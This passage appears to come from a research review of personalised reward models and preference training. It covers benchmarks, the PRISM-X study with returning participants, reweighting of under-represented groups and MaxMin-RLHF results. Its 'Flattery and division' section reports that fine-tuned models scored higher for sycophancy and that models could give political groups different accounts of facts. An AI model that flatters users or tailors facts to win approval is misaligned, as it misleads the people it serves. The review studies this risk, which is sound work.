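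Other tests measure personalisation more directly. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the answers in each pair are equally good in general and differ only in whether they meet a particular user's needs. Leading reward models still do poorly on these pairs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests models on new users with new prompts, which is closer to real use. Each PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, so the researchers couldn't use the original data for this test without changing it.

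Cai and colleagues also tried to protect the users whom their model predicted worst. Giving all the weight to the hardest users made training unstable, so they increased the weight gradually with a user's loss. Focusing on the hardest tenth of users in each batch didn't help those users and lowered overall accuracy. The version they chose, which emphasises the harder half, raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%, a gain smaller than the typical variation between runs.

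Many of these low-scoring users may not have had unusual preferences. If a model had the same 65% chance of predicting any user's choice correctly, and each user had ten test comparisons, its accuracy on the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 37%. A method that concentrates on such users is mostly responding to random variation.

### A test with returning users

The best evidence on personalisation comes from people judging the models built for them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to return two years after their original ratings. Each talked with four unnamed models. Three were based on Llama 3.1 8B: the standard version, one with further DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one with personalised DPO training. The fourth, sometimes a larger Llama, received a description of the user in its prompt.

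Personalised DPO gives each user a short learned code, which the model receives along with the prompt. The model trains on each comparison with both that user's code and a generic code shared by everyone, so that it can later use the generic code for new users.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with standard Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
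| DPO on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Standard Llama | 22.0% | |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

Personalisation added only about 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, to what ordinary DPO achieved with the same data. The experiment doesn't show how well the generic code works for newcomers, because everyone in it had helped to train the models.

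Models whose prompts described the user's demographics had an average rating of only 52, compared with 59 when the description summarised the user's earlier choices and 65 for personalised DPO. This supports the objection that demographic groups are a crude guide to what individuals want. However, models with a description in the prompt also wrote shorter answers, which explains much of their disadvantage.

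The same experiment raises doubts about simulated users, which many of these methods depend on. GPT-4o simulated each participant and ranked the four models based on the real conversations. Its overall ranking was close to the human one, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

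### Flattery and division

Personalised training may reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, the two fine-tuned models scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. But specific, tailored content was more strongly associated with high ratings than flattery was. The scores combine both fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether personalisation caused more flattery than ordinary DPO on the same ratings.

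Developers can limit the problem by not personalising flattery, though they would need to measure it separately, since users partly reward it in their ratings. They can also let people state their preferences openly. Participants rated such methods 74 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 53 for having a system infer preferences from their behaviour or personal characteristics. Stated preferences also seem fairly durable. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their views.

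Division is harder to measure. A model that learned people's politics could give supporters and opponents of a policy different accounts of the same facts, and both might be satisfied. In defence of personalisation, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) proves that if companies can personalise their models, and the companies' aims together meet a certain condition, every user can do as well as with a fully aligned model, even when no company shares that user's goals. But the proof measures success by what each user wants, so it doesn't count harm to a shared understanding of the facts. Personalising units and tone while keeping factual claims the same for everyone would avoid much of the risk.

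### Groups and scenarios with no data

None of these methods can give weight to a group that supplied no comparisons, such as home cooks if none of them judged the recipes. Even when a group supplied a few, reweighting is a poor substitute for more data. If home cooks supplied 20 of 2,000 pairs, giving them half the total weight would make each of their pairs count 99 times as much as an engineer's, including any pair a cook mislabeled with a misplaced click. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 2,000 pairs would then be only about as informative as 79 equally weighted ones.

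Collecting another 1,960 comparisons from home cooks would give the two groups equal weight without this loss. That would cost about $200 to $1,400 at the 10 to 70 cents per label that the Skywork project reported, though recruiting people from a rare group could cost much more. *MaxMin-RLHF* tested what a balanced sample can add by training a single ordinary reward model on different mixtures of two simulated groups and measuring how accurately the model predicted each group's choices.

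| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |

Changing the ratio of the larger group to the smaller one from 10 to 1 to an even split raised accuracy for the smaller group by 28 points and lowered it for the larger group by 5. After RLHF, the same change raised the smaller group's win rates by 7 to 8 points. MaxMin-RLHF added another 8 points for the first pair of groups, but only 2 to 3 points for the other two pairs. One model could serve both groups fairly well because they didn't want opposite things on every prompt. In the recipe example, the groups do want opposite things, so balanced data would only produce a tie.

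*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that personalised models also need varied training data, from people who differ enough to reveal the dimensions along which preferences vary. If none of these people avoided gluten, a model might never learn a scoring function for gluten. If a new user with coeliac disease then repeatedly chose gluten-free recipes, the model would only adjust the weights of functions that measure something else.

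PRISM-X provides less direct evidence for recruiting a broad range of raters. DPO on ratings from people in many countries improved the standard model, but the experiment did not include a model trained on the same number of ratings from a narrower group. The gain could have come from more training or longer answers just as easily as from the variety of raters.

Its results on prompts are more encouraging. The fine-tuned models kept their advantage on emotional wellbeing, one of the four conversation topics, even though it had not been part of the original PRISM study. Models therefore don't always fail on a missing scenario, but the developers could only find this out by asking people to try it.
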